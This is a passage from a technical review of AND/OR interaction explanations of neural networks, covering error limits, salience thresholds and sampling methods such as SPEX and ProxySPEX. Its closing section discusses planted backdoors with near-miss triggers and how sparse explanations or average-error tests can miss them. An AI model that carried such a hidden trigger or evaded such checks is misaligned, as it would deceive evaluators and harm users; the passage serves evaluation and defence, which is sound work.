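An interaction that appears in only one network could be a measurement error, a trace of a memorised training sample, or a lasting peculiarity of that network. For each case, the table lists the expected results of several checks. These are predictions based on the arguments above, not measurements.

| Check | Measurement error | Memorised sample | Lasting peculiarity |
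|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same masked inputs again | Often changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Use higher numerical precision | Shrinks if rounding caused it | Stays nearly the same | Stays nearly the same |
| Perturb the input slightly | Changes | May change | May change |
| Train a second network on the same data | Doesn't reappear reliably | May reappear | Usually absent |
| Retrain from the same start without the suspected sample | No consistent effect | Shrinks | Likely to remain |

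The experiments above rely mainly on perturbations, comparisons between networks and comparisons between training and test data. These help to identify interactions that are fragile or don't generalise. But interactions from a memorised sample and interactions from random error could both fail all three tests. A change under perturbation is especially ambiguous, because the perturbed input is a new input with its own exact interactions.

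Running the network again is the quickest way to find random errors. Chen and colleagues needed about 45 seconds per sentence to extract interactions from both BERT models, so repeating the calculation is practical. The researcher should fix the AND-OR split first or use AND interactions alone. Otherwise, different starting values for the split can change the interactions even when the network's outputs are identical. These starting values, not instability in the network, caused the low overlap between repeated extractions from the same BERT model.

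Retraining without a suspected sample would be a better test of memorisation. A memorised interaction should weaken when its sample is removed, provided the starting parameters and the order of the remaining data stay as close as possible to the original run. Several runs with unrelated samples removed would show how much the interaction varies even when the suspected sample is kept. This is practical for small classifiers but takes a lot of compute for large language models.

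Researchers can also compare a network before and after pruning, which removes some of its parameters. If a high-order interaction vanishes after pruning while the outputs on masked inputs barely change, it probably had little influence on behaviour. If the outputs also change substantially, dropping the interaction from the explanation would lose something that mattered. The researcher should extract each network's interactions separately, using the same fixed rule, rather than with a joint loss like the one in Li and colleagues' 2026 pruning study.

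## How large an error should be allowed?

The allowable error depends on what a reader wants to predict, so no single percentage suits every network and input. Published methods nevertheless use fixed percentages, with little justification. It would be better to state the limit in the units of the output, tighten it where a small error would reverse a decision, and check the error again after removing small terms.

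### Published settings

Most methods set the slack limit and the salience threshold separately. The slack limit caps the error on each output before any terms are dropped, and the salience threshold determines which terms are dropped. Some comparisons keep a fixed number of terms instead.

| Quantity | Value | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Slack limit | 5% of \|v(N) − v(∅)\| | Li and Zhang |
| Slack limit | 2% of the same gap | Chen and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
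| Slack limit | 2% of the gap's average over many inputs | Cheng and colleagues |
| Salience threshold | 5% of the largest effect | Chen and colleagues; Ren and colleagues, for language models |
| Salience threshold | 10% of the largest effect | Ren and colleagues, for a small network on tabular data |
| Salience threshold | 2% of the average gap | Cheng and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues, in the study of confusing samples |
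| Number of terms | The strongest 50 or 100 | Chen and colleagues |

Where the papers state these limits, they explain why they allow slack but not why they chose those percentages. Li and Zhang present slack as a trade-off between accuracy and brevity and say only that the limit "can be set as" 5%. The 2% limit seems to have become a convention. Cheng and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2026) both credited the slack step to Li and Zhang but used 2%.

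The choice of salience threshold can matter a great deal. For the tabular network that Ren and colleagues tested, lowering the threshold from 10% to the 5% they use for language models would double the theoretical bound on the number of salient interactions from 229 to about 458, nearly half of all possible interactions.

Chen and colleagues find that their extraction method shows more interactions shared between two networks than the older method does. They vary the number of retained terms when they measure this, which tests whether the result depends on that number, but not whether it depends on the slack limit.

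### Why one setting does not fix the other

The slack limit is often a percentage of the change in output between the fully masked and the full input, while the salience threshold is a percentage of the largest effect. Suppose the largest effect is 10, but negative effects offset most of it, so the output rises by only 2. A 2% slack limit is then 0.04, while a 5% salience threshold is 0.5. Dropping a single effect of 0.4, which is below the threshold, causes an error ten times the slack limit.

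The slack limit can also be larger than the salience threshold. If ten parts each add 1 to the output, the slack limit is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.05. Suppose one pair of parts also has an effect of 0.15. The threshold would keep this effect, but the optimiser can remove it first by shifting every output in which both parts are present by 0.15, which is within the slack limit. An explanation can therefore omit a term three times as large as the threshold.

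Ren and colleagues' proof requires the threshold to be much smaller than the average change in the output under masking. Their experiments base the threshold on the largest effect, which doesn't guarantee that it is small enough. The ten-part parity function from earlier is an extreme case, since 5% of its largest effect is about 51, far more than its output ever changes.

Cheng and colleagues set both the threshold and the slack to 2% of the average gap. This makes the two easier to compare, but the total error can still exceed 2%. Two dropped effects with the same sign, each just below the threshold, can add almost 4% to the 2% that the slack allows.

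The combined size of the dropped terms depends on how quickly the effects shrink. Ren and colleagues report that the strength of most interactions below the threshold decreases roughly exponentially. In an invented example, each effect is about 5.8% smaller than the one before, so effects fall to 5% of the largest after 50 terms. If the explanation keeps only those 50, the dropped terms have a combined size of 0.86 times the largest effect. Reducing this to 0.05 times the largest effect would require keeping 98 terms, with a threshold of about 0.3% of the largest effect.

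Instead of relying on such estimates, a researcher who has already recorded all 2^n outputs can apply the threshold, compute the remaining error on every masked input, and lower the threshold until the largest error is acceptable. This does not require running the network again.

### What 5% means on a log-odds scale

Suppose v is a log-odds score for a yes-or-no decision, and it rises by 10 between the fully masked and the full input. A 5% limit allows an error of 0.5. If the network's score on some masked input is 0.2, the explanation may give −0.3. The probability of "yes" falls from 0.55 to 0.43, so the explanation predicts the opposite decision. Even a 2% limit allows a score of 0, which favors neither decision.

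The same error hardly matters for a confident decision. A fall in the log-odds from 6 to 5.5 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 99.6%. An error of b in the log-odds changes the probability by at most b/4, and the change is largest near a probability of one half.

But a reader may care about the small chance of failure rather than the decision. An error of 0.5 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.65 at every score. In the confident case, the probability of the wrong answer can rise from about 0.25% to 0.41%. Whether this matters depends on how often people use the network and how serious a failure would be.

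If the full input has the score of 0.2, the explanation may get the network's decision wrong. This is a realistic risk because minimising the L1 norm can push the explanation's prediction for the full input to the edge of the permitted range, as in the three-part example. If only some masked inputs have scores close to zero, the explanation can still be right about the original input but wrong about what would happen if someone removed a word.

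### When the budget vanishes

The usual slack limit depends on only two of the 2^n outputs, v(N) and v(∅). For example, a film review might contain strong praise and equally strong criticism. Its score is 1.0 with every word masked and 1.1 with none masked, but it ranges from −3 to 5 when only some are masked. The difference between v(N) and v(∅) is 0.1, so a 5% limit is 0.005 and a 2% limit is 0.002.

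These limits are too strict to be useful. The bfloat16 format can round a value between 4 and 8 by up to about 0.016, so the explanation would have to reproduce rounding errors as if they were the network's behaviour. The slack step was meant to remove such irregularities, but it can remove almost none of them under limits this strict.

The parity function shows how arbitrary the limit can be. With nine parts, v(N) is 1 and v(∅) is −1, so a limit of 5% of their difference is 0.1. With ten parts, v(N) and v(∅) are both −1, so the limit is zero, even though the function's outputs vary just as much as with nine parts.

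Averaging the gap over many inputs, as Cheng and colleagues do, keeps the limit from falling to zero on a single input, but it can make the limit too loose for inputs whose output changes little under masking. If the average gap is 8, a 2% limit is 0.16. An input whose masked outputs all lie between 0 and 0.3 then needs no interactions, because a constant of 0.15 is within the limit everywhere. That may be acceptable in a study of average behaviour, but the constant doesn't explain how masking changes the output for this input.

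A better scale for a single input would be the range or standard deviation of its outputs over all the masks. For the film review, 2% of the range is 0.16. The standard deviation is usually more stable, because the range can depend on one unusual mask. Either would also work for parity. But a percentage of the variation doesn't show which errors matter, and the methods below are different attempts to determine this.

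### Measuring the noise

One option is to match the network's outputs only as closely as the network can reproduce them. This requires measurable noise, such as rounding or a random step in the network. For rounding, a researcher could run every masked input in both low and high precision and set the error limit at the largest difference between the two outputs.

Chen and colleagues introduce slack to remove noise, and for every network they set it at 2% of the gap between two outputs. But noise does not necessarily grow in proportion to that gap. If the gap is 6, the limit is 0.12, nearly eight times the largest rounding error for outputs between 4 and 8, so most of the slack would be available for simplifying the network's real behaviour.

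Measuring the noise level would also give a reason to set a different salience threshold for each order, whereas the published thresholds are the same for all orders. For outputs of this size, rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.009. If they are independent, a threshold of three standard deviations of the resulting error in the interaction would be about 0.05 for a pair and 0.86 for an interaction among ten parts.

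The noise level is best treated as a minimum for the error limit. Matching outputs more precisely than that is pointless, but a reader may accept a much larger error for a shorter explanation. Setting the limit equal to the noise level would also allow no error in a network with no measurable noise.

### Protecting the decision

Another option is to base the limit on each output's distance from the decision boundary. For a yes-or-no decision, the boundary is a log-odds score of 0. A researcher could allow an error of half the distance, up to 0.5. An output of 0.2 would then have a limit of 0.1, while an output of 8 would have a limit of 0.5. If the explanation stayed within these limits after the small terms were removed, it would give the same decision as the network on every masked input.

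Li and Zhang's algorithm could already do this, because their formula has a separate limit for each masked input, although they suggest using the same value for all of them. Varying the limits wouldn't make the optimisation harder in principle, since it would still be a linear program.

The explanation gets longer when many masked inputs have outputs near the boundary. Some of these inputs may be meaningless fragments that no reader will ask about, so the researcher could relax their error limits and keep strict limits only for the full input and for masks that remove one or two parts.

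This method needs more care when there are several possible answers. A language model may choose a word with a probability of 0.3, or a log-odds score of −0.85. If the next most likely word has a probability of 0.29, a tiny change could reverse the choice, but if no other word is above 0.01, the choice is secure. The chosen word's score is the same in both cases, so to locate the boundary, the researcher would have to explain the difference between the scores of the two leading words and check that masking doesn't bring a third word into the lead.

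### Looking for a bend in the curve

A researcher can also plot the error against the number of retained terms and stop where adding more terms reduces the error only slightly. This requires only the recorded outputs and a rule for ordering the terms. The earlier comparisons of the explained ratio and R² with the number of terms apply versions of this method to interaction explanations. A curve of the largest error would also be useful.

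The curve may not have a natural bend. If the effects shrink exponentially, each new term reduces the combined size of the dropped terms by the same percentage, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale it seems to bend, but where it bends depends on how far the axes extend. The curve is therefore better for finding how many terms a chosen error limit requires than for choosing the limit.

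### Counting bits

Under the minimum description length principle, from information theory, the best explanation is the one that minimizes a single total, which replaces the error limit. This total is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover every output to a fixed precision. Calculating it requires a code for the terms and a statistical model of the errors.

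With ten parts, describing a term takes about 21 bits: 10 to identify the set of parts, one to distinguish AND from OR, and perhaps 10 for the size of the effect. If the errors on the 1,024 masked inputs roughly follow a normal distribution, adding a term shortens the description of the errors by more than 21 bits only if it reduces their standard deviation by at least 1.4%.

This gives a clear stopping rule, but it weights every masked input equally, as the mean squared error does, so it may drop a high-order effect that reverses the decision on the full input. The result also depends on the choice of code. The fixed percentages in the table don't come from such a calculation, and the L1 norm can't replace one because it penalizes the size of the effects instead of the number of terms.

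### Weighing the cost of mistakes

The most direct method is to weigh the harm from wrong predictions against the effort of reading a longer explanation. Suppose a reader will use an explanation to predict 100 decisions. One version has 20 terms and gets three decisions wrong, while another has 50 terms and gets one wrong. Each term takes a minute to read. If a mistake wastes 10 minutes, the short version takes 50 minutes in total and the long one 60. If a mistake wastes an hour, the totals are 200 and 110 minutes, and the longer explanation is better.

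Setting an error limit requires a specific use, a list of the masked inputs that matter, and an estimate of the harm from each kind of error. A researcher who publishes a general method usually has none of these, but can still report the error at several explanation lengths, so that readers can choose a length based on how much harm errors would do in their own use.

Li and colleagues do something similar with another threshold in their pruning study. They treat a part of a network as sensitive if pruning it substantially increases test loss, and they set the cut-off between 0.25 and 1.00, depending on the model. They do not adjust their slack limit in this way.

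Their results also show why the choice of measure matters. Light pruning removed most of the strength of the high-order interactions in two image classifiers but left their accuracy at about 92%. The removed interactions had positive and negative effects, and about 96% of the total size of these effects cancelled out. An explanation could apparently omit most of these interactions if only accuracy mattered, but accuracy doesn't measure changes in confidence, and the remaining 4% can be large. For example, if the removed effects had a total size of 50 log-odds units, their net effect would still be 2 units, enough to move a probability from 0.5 to 0.88.

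To test how much the result depends on the chosen method, a researcher can repeat the extraction with half and double the slack limit, then vary the salience threshold separately. The AND-OR split should start from the same values each time. An interaction that appears at only one setting is weak evidence about the network.

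## What can be guaranteed when only some masks are tested?

Bounding the error on every masked version of an input with n parts requires running the network on all 2^n versions, unless the researcher makes assumptions about the network. That is about a million runs for 20 parts and about 10^30 for 100. Studies of longer inputs therefore either explain a few chosen parts completely, which gives a full guarantee for those parts only, or run the network on a sample of masks. Sampling gives either a guarantee that depends on assumptions about the interactions or an average error over the kind of masks sampled.

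### What one untested mask can hide

Suppose an explanation fits the network's output on every masked input except x_T, which was not tested. The network's output on x_T could still be anything. A spike of size c there would leave every tested output unchanged and cause an error of c.

Assuming that few interactions are non-zero rules out spikes on inputs with many parts masked, but not spikes close to the original input. If T leaves out r parts, the spike is a sum of 2^r AND interactions, each of size c, with alternating signs. With 20 parts masked, that is about a million interactions, so a sparse function can't contain the spike, but with one part masked it is only two.

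A limit on the order of the interactions helps more. If no interaction involves more than d parts, the recursion used to prove uniqueness can compute all of them from the outputs on masked inputs that keep at most d parts. With 100 parts, this takes 5,051 runs of the network for d = 2 but about 79 million for d = 5.

### Explaining ten parts and leaving the rest in place

Many studies of AND and OR interactions choose about ten words or image patches as parts and never mask the rest. They can then test every mask (1,024 for ten parts), but their explanations cover only the chosen parts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

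The unchosen parts still affect the result. Let U be the set of unchosen parts. Because the AND explanation is unique, the effect that the study finds for a chosen set S is

I′(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ U} I(S ∪ L)

This adds up every interaction that combines S with any of the unchosen parts. In the three-part example, leaving part 3 in place gives the pair {1,2} its earlier value of 2.2 instead of 2. In a long text, what looks like an interaction between two words may depend on 30 other words.

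Redundant words cause the opposite problem. If a review contains both "boring" and "disappointing" but only "boring" is among the chosen parts, masking "boring" may change nothing, because "disappointing" keeps the model's prediction negative. The explanation then gives "boring" no effect.

Masking every possible subset of ten chosen words in a 100-word text produces 1,024 versions, each with at least 90 words left. This helps readers who care about small changes to the real input, but the guarantee does not cover the removal of any other word. A random set of ten words has only a 1 in 110 chance of including a given pair. Covering every pair would take at least 110 sets and about 113,000 model runs.

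### Searching for sparse AND interactions

The sparse Möbius transform, introduced in *Learning to Understand*, looks for the non-zero AND interactions without testing every mask:

1. Assign the parts to b groups, which may overlap, and run the network on the 2^b masks that remove whole groups.
2. Apply the AND formula to these outputs as if each group were one part. Each result, or bin, is the sum of all the interactions that touch exactly the same groups.
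3. Repeat this with some extra parts masked throughout. An interaction disappears from its bin if it contains any of them. If a bin's total always either stays the same or falls to zero, the algorithm concludes that it holds one interaction, and the pattern shows which parts that interaction contains.
4. Do the same with other groupings, and subtract each identified interaction from their bins. A bin that held two interactions may then hold one, which the algorithm can identify in turn.

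In the paper's example, a six-word sentence with four non-zero interactions takes 56 runs instead of 64. The saving grows quickly with length. If K interactions among n parts are non-zero, the number of runs grows in proportion to K·n when the interactions can have any order, and to K·t·log n when none involves more than t parts. With 100 parts, 50 interactions and t = 5, K·t·log n is about 1,700 (using base-2 logarithms), which must still be multiplied by an unstated constant.

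The proofs assume that the non-zero interactions fall on random, independent sets of parts and that all other interactions are exactly zero. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the algorithm recovers the whole function approaches 1 as the problem grows, and a recovered function is exact on every mask. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a real network. The researchers point out that two words with a strong interaction are likely to appear together in larger interactions.

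A noise-robust version relaxes the requirement of exact sparsity. It uses more of the extra masks in step 3, but the number of runs still grows in proportion to K·t·log n. Its theorem assumes that each bin has independent random noise and that all non-zero interactions have the same size, although the researchers expect a minimum size to be enough in practice. The theorem adds this noise after the AND formula has combined the outputs, which avoids a harder case. Errors in the outputs themselves would grow in step 2, as they do for any high-order interaction.

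*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by many of the same researchers, reports that the algorithm fails in practice because the AND basis amplifies noise.

The original tests were more favourable. The algorithm fully recovered artificial functions with 1,000 parts and 100 interactions from on the order of 100,000 runs. The researchers tested real models on the inputs of about 20 parts mentioned earlier. For diagnosing breast cancer and judging sentiment, the transform fit much better than Shapley values with the same number of terms. For multiple-choice questions it fit only slightly better, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer. These tests provide little evidence of how well the algorithm works on the longer inputs it is intended for.

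### Choosing each mask from earlier outputs

The algorithms that Erginbas and colleagues published in 2026 choose each mask based on the results of earlier ones. They start with the full input, whose output is the sum of all the interactions. Masking a group of parts splits this total into the sum of the interactions that involve any part in the group and the sum of those that don't. In the three-part example, masking part 3 lowers the output from 3.3 to 3, so the interactions that involve part 3 add up to 0.3. The algorithms keep splitting the interactions into smaller sets and discard any set whose total is zero.

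To find s non-zero interactions of order d or lower, the fully adaptive version needs a number of runs proportional to s·d·log(n/d). Erginbas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log s. A second version needs up to d times as many runs but far fewer rounds, so a researcher can run many masks in parallel. Neither version needs the interactions to fall on random sets.

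Both need exact sparsity, and no group of non-zero interactions may add up to zero. If the effects on {2,3} and {1,2,3} were 0.1 and −0.1, the total for part 3 would be zero and the algorithm would discard both interactions. The explanation would then be wrong whenever parts 2 and 3 are in place without part 1. Trained networks fit these conditions poorly because they have many small interactions, and much of their effect cancels out. The demonstrations use hypergraphs from logic circuits and metabolic networks, where exact zeros are natural.

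### Squared error in the parity basis

SPEX avoids the noise problem by using parity functions instead of AND terms. The parity function of a set S is 1 when an even number of its parts are in place and −1 when the number is odd. Any function of the masks is a unique sum of them:

v(T) = Σ_S F(S) · (−1)^(|S ∩ T|)

The numbers F(S) are called Fourier coefficients. Each one is an average of the outputs, with a plus or minus sign on each output, so small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients.

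Averages also make the squared error simple. The product of two different parity functions is another parity function, and it averages to zero over all masks because it is positive on exactly half of them. When we square the residual and take the average, every term for a pair of different coefficients vanishes:

mean of e(T)² = Σ_{S dropped} F(S)²

Each dropped coefficient adds its own square to the average, regardless of what else the explanation drops. In the AND basis, the same average instead has a term for every pair of dropped interactions.

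The coefficients for the three-part example are:

| Set | AND interaction | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.05 |
| {1} | 1 | −1.025 |
| {2} | 0 | −0.55 |
| {3} | 0 | −0.05 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 0.525 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0.025 |
| {2,3} | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.2 | −0.025 |

Dropping the four coefficients that involve part 3 gives a mean squared error of 2 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.025² = 0.00625. The largest error is 0.15, the sum of the four coefficients' sizes. Such a sum is always an upper limit on the error, because a parity function is never larger than 1. But calculating it requires the size of every dropped coefficient, which a sample of masks does not provide.

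The Fourier representation has two drawbacks. It is less sparse, since all eight Fourier coefficients are non-zero here, compared with four AND interactions. It also splits each interaction into smaller terms. In general, an AND interaction of order k and size c has 2^k Fourier coefficients, each of size c/2^k, so their squares add up to c²/2^k.

The other drawback appears when a researcher converts the result back into AND interactions:

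I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{S′ ⊇ S} F(S′)

This conversion is algebraically straightforward, as Kang and colleagues say, but it multiplies any error in the coefficients by 2^|S|, or 32 for an interaction of order 5. In the example, dropping only the coefficient of −0.025 changes the effect of {1,2} from 2 to 2.1. The parity basis is therefore safer for predicting outputs than for calculating individual AND effects.

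### SPEX and ProxySPEX on long inputs

SPEX also sorts coefficients into bins and looks for bins that a single coefficient dominates. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code from digital communications. The pattern of signs in such a bin then identifies the parts involved, even if smaller coefficients reverse some of them. With the published settings, the basic decoder is certain to succeed only if the number of parts plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

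Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and on two sets of questions: DROP, which requires steps such as counting, and HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used DistilBERT for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the questions. They measured R², with the mean subtracted, on 10,000 random masks per input. The last column gives the best score for a method without interactions.

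| Task | Parts | Network runs | R², SPEX | R², single parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews | 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Reviews | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
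| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews does not test sampling, because inputs of up to 14 words have fewer masks than the planned number of runs. The R² scores for long inputs, 0.71 and 0.48, are more informative. They correspond to typical errors of about 54% and 72% of the standard deviation of the outputs. The explanations for these inputs describe general tendencies but would predict individual outputs poorly.

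The number of coefficients SPEX found fell from about 370 in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest. R² fell too, so this probably reflects what SPEX could detect rather than simpler model behaviour on long texts. At medium lengths, a regression on every interaction of up to three parts sometimes did better, scoring 0.72 to SPEX's 0.67 on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) rates SPEX as highly transferable in principle but objects that it has been tried on only a handful of datasets.

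*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same R² with about a tenth as many runs. It runs the network on uniformly random masks and trains boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, to imitate the network's outputs. The Fourier coefficients of a tree are easy to calculate exactly, and keeping only about 200 of them loses almost no accuracy.

The experiments used inputs of n = 60 to 512 parts and between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) runs, which is roughly 700 runs for the shortest inputs at the lowest setting and 37,000 for the longest at the highest. On 1,000 held-out masks per input, R² was on average about 15 to 25% higher than for a lasso on single parts.

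The trees work well because when a set of parts has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too. In two tasks, if a set had one of the largest coefficients, over 80% of its subsets with one part fewer did too. Butler and colleagues treat this pattern as a property of language models, but some of it must come from the basis, since a single AND interaction produces a coefficient for each of its subsets. The method is weaker when the pattern is missing. A tree grows one split at a time, and no single split reduces the error if the output depends only on the parity of five parts. The trees did poorly on artificial functions built from ten such parities.

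### What a held-out score establishes

Testing an explanation on held-out masks, which the researcher did not use to build it, shows whether it predicts new outputs or only fits the old ones. The resulting R² estimates an average over the distribution that produced the masks. In both papers, this distribution keeps each part with probability one half.

Such masks rarely leave the input nearly intact, especially when it is long. With 100 parts, fewer than one mask in a billion keeps 80 or more. A high score therefore means the explanation works for texts with about half their words missing. It could still fail on the full text, or on the text with one word removed.

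Kang and colleagues also mask the parts that an explanation ranks as most influential and measure how much the network's output changes. These masks can be much closer to the full input, but the test shows whether the chosen parts matter rather than whether the explanation predicts the output.

The same held-out runs could also bound the share of masks with large errors, which is a stronger statement than an average. If none of 10,000 random masks has an error above b, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of all masks do. With 1,000 test masks, the figure is 0.3%. But for 100 parts, 0.03% is still about 4 × 10^26 masks, and the test does not limit how large their errors can be.

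Some sets of masks are small enough to test completely with a moderate number of runs. For an input with 100 parts, 5,051 runs cover the full input and every version with one or two parts masked. The largest error in those runs bounds the error for that set, without any assumption about sparsity or interaction order.

### How many random masks reveal an order-15 interaction?

A uniformly random mask keeps all the parts of an order-15 AND interaction in place with probability 1/2^15, or once in 32,768 draws. The chance of seeing the interaction active at least once in m draws is

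1 − (1 − 1/32,768)^m

The chance that the interaction appears at least once reaches 95% at about 98,000 draws, more than twice the number of runs that SPEX used on its longest inputs. The chance is 26% in a held-out test with 10,000 masks and 3% with 1,000. Even if the interaction appears once, it may go unnoticed, because one error of 10 among 10,000 masks raises the mean squared error by only 0.01. If the outputs have a variance of 4, this lowers R² by 0.0025. Reporting the largest held-out error would reveal the failure.

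The result depends heavily on how the researcher draws the masks:

| How the masks are drawn | Chance that all 15 parts are in place | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each part with probability 0.5 | 1 in 32,768 | about 98,000 |
| Keep each part with probability 0.7 | 1 in 211 | 630 |
| Keep each part with probability 0.9 | 1 in 4.9 | 13 |
| Pick a number from 0 to n, then keep that many parts at random | 1 in 16 | 47 |

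The total number of parts makes no difference to these figures, as long as there are at least 15.

Keeping more parts makes other effects harder to detect. An OR interaction among five parts disappears only when all five are masked. This happens once in 32 uniformly random masks, but only once in 100,000 if each part stays with probability 0.9, so the interaction would look like a constant. Picking how many parts to keep before picking which ones is a good compromise, because it produces both nearly complete inputs and small fragments.

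Seeing that an interaction is active also doesn't identify its parts. Suppose an interaction involves 15 of an input's 100 parts. A uniformly random mask that keeps all 15 also keeps about 42 others. Ruling those out with more random masks would take about seven active cases, or roughly 230,000 draws. A researcher who notices the first active case can instead remove the kept parts one at a time, which takes about 57 more runs if no other interaction interferes.

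The full input is an even better starting point because every AND interaction is active there. A single run on it will show that the explanation has missed one, unless other errors cancel out the omission.

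## Can a small residual hide behaviour that matters for safety?

An explanation with a low average error can still have a large error on the input that matters, and even a small error can change a decision. An error limit that holds for every masked version of an input rules out much more. But it covers only that input, one output score and the parts that the researcher masked, so even a residual of zero gives no information about behaviour beyond these.

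### What a limit on every mask rules out

Suppose the residual is at most b in size on every masked version of an input, after the researcher has removed the small terms. The omitted effects then never move the output by more than b on any of these versions. If v̂(T) is the explanation's prediction for x_T, any two masked versions satisfy

|(v(T) − v(T′)) − (v̂(T) − v̂(T′))| = |e(T) − e(T′)| ≤ 2b

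The limit for a change is 2b because the two errors can have opposite signs.

For example, suppose b is 0.12 and two phrases together raise the log-odds of a harmful answer from −4 to 4. The explanation must then predict a rise of at least 7.76, however many parts the behaviour depends on and however few masked inputs show it. The residual therefore cannot hide an abrupt change like this.

Behaviour that matters for safety can be hard to recognise even in an exact list of interaction terms. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a network to appear when the input contains a certain trigger. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, a similar but not identical trigger may also activate it. Suppose the score rises by 8 whenever at least four of six words are present. The exact AND explanation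 has 15 order-4 effects of 8, six order-5 effects of −32 and one order-6 effect of 80. These add up to 8 on the full input, but few readers would see the simple rule behind them. Dropping the order-6 term as noise would turn the predicted rise of 8 into a fall of 72.

Computing predictions from the explanation is therefore better than scanning its largest terms. Butler and colleagues do this by searching for the r parts whose removal would change the predicted output most. With a sparse set of Fourier coefficients, the search is an integer program that takes negligible time compared with running the language model. An evaluator can then run the network with those parts removed.

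### Behaviour that needs many parts together

An average error gives no such protection, because it gives little weight to high-order AND terms. In an invented example, an input has 100 parts, and 12 of them must all be present to produce an effect of 8 on the log-odds. If the outputs have a variance of 4, omitting this effect lowers R² by 0.004. But on the full input, the network may give the answer a probability of 98% while the explanation implies 2%.

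ProxySPEX would probably miss this effect. Even at the highest setting that Butler and colleagues tested, it uses about 5,300 random masks for an input of 100 parts. Only one or two of these would keep all 12 parts, so the decision trees would have almost nothing to learn from. Even if the trees learned the effect exactly, it would be spread equally over 4,096 Fourier coefficients. The explanation keeps only 200 of them, which would reproduce less than 5% of the effect on the full input.

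The method relies on large high-order coefficients being accompanied by large lower-order ones. That pattern does not help here, because each of the 4,096 coefficients has a magnitude of only 0.002. The evidence for the pattern is also limited, because Butler and colleagues measured it in functions that SPEX had learned, after adding masks until R² exceeded 0.9. Interactions that SPEX cannot detect would not appear in those functions, so the measurements can't show whether those interactions follow the pattern.

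### Small errors that change an outcome

The earlier log-odds example concerned a decision at a probability of one half, but safety systems often act at much lower probabilities. A filter might block a response when the probability of harm exceeds 1%, which is a log-odds score of −4.6. If the network's score is −4.4 and the explanation gives −4.7, the probabilities are 1.2% and 0.9%. The filter blocks the response, but it would not if it used the explanation's score. An error limit of 0.3 would allow this discrepancy, even though it looks strict for a score that ranges over 10 units.

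Long outputs raise a different problem, because one number summarises many tokens. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity of the original answer, which is the average log-probability of its tokens. Over 200 tokens, even an error of 0.05 in this average adds up to 10, which changes the probability of the whole text by a factor of about 22,000. Errors of 0.05 on each token with independent random signs would typically add up to only 0.7, a factor of two.

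Averaging can also hide a large change in a single important word. Suppose masking one sentence lowers the log-probability of the word "not" by 6 and leaves the other 199 tokens unchanged. The average falls by only 0.03. An explanation could omit this change and stay within a limit of 0.05, although the model would almost certainly no longer write "not".

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the legal study mentioned earlier, adds up the log-odds of the tokens instead. A change in one word then counts in full, but a percentage limit becomes looser as the answer gets longer. If the log-odds of each of 200 tokens rise by 0.5 between the fully masked and the full input, the total gap is 100 and a 2% limit allows an error of 2, which is enough to move one token's log-odds from 1 to −1.

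Both scores measure the probability of each original token given the original tokens before it, so they don't capture what the model would write after a different first word. In real generation, a small change in the probabilities of two almost equally likely first words can lead to a completely different answer.

### Behaviour outside the explanation

An exact explanation of an input that lacks a backdoor's trigger gives no information about the backdoor, because normally none of the input's 2^n masked versions contains the trigger. Reducing the error limit from 5% to zero therefore makes no difference, and the evaluator needs to test other inputs.

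Testing many ordinary inputs may still reveal signs of a backdoor. The TrojAI report describes "side-effect inputs", which contain no trigger but get a different output from the backdoored network than from a benign one. The more side-effect inputs there are, the better the chance of finding an anomaly without knowing the trigger. Masking can also reveal behaviour that depends on something being absent. For example, if a model acts differently when a warning is missing from its instructions, masking the warning will show the difference.

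A reassuring result for one input or network may not hold for another, because the overfitted interactions that Zhang and colleagues found are concentrated in certain inputs, and these inputs usually differ between networks.

The choice of score to explain also affects what an explanation can miss. Lou and colleagues explain a model's confidence in one next token at a time, such as "rules". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, all other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Even an exact explanation of the 0.9 doesn't show whether the 0.1 belongs to harmless alternatives or to one harmful answer. The harmful answer's probability is at most 0.1, which may be low enough for some uses but not for a system that answers a million requests a day.

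Finally, the researcher may never mask the part of the input that matters. If a phrase in the fixed background raises the score by 5 on every masked input, only the constant v(∅) changes. An unusually high constant is therefore worth investigating, although many explanations plot only the other terms. A phrase that affects the score only in combination with a word chosen for masking is harder to notice, because its influence is added to that word's effect.

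Masking the background as one extra part would reveal these effects but double the number of masks. If the extra part matters, the evaluator could then split the background further. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of interpretation methods for language models, warns that readers may "mistakenly assume that interpretation guarantees safety". It gives this warning because it covers only four safety concerns, but the warning applies equally well to an explanation with a small residual and a narrow scope.

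### Tests with known faults and known interactions

A direct test would plant a behaviour in a network, compute the network's interactions, and check whether the sparse explanation keeps the relevant terms. A limited search found several similar experiments but no published test of this kind for dropped AND or OR terms, although one may exist.

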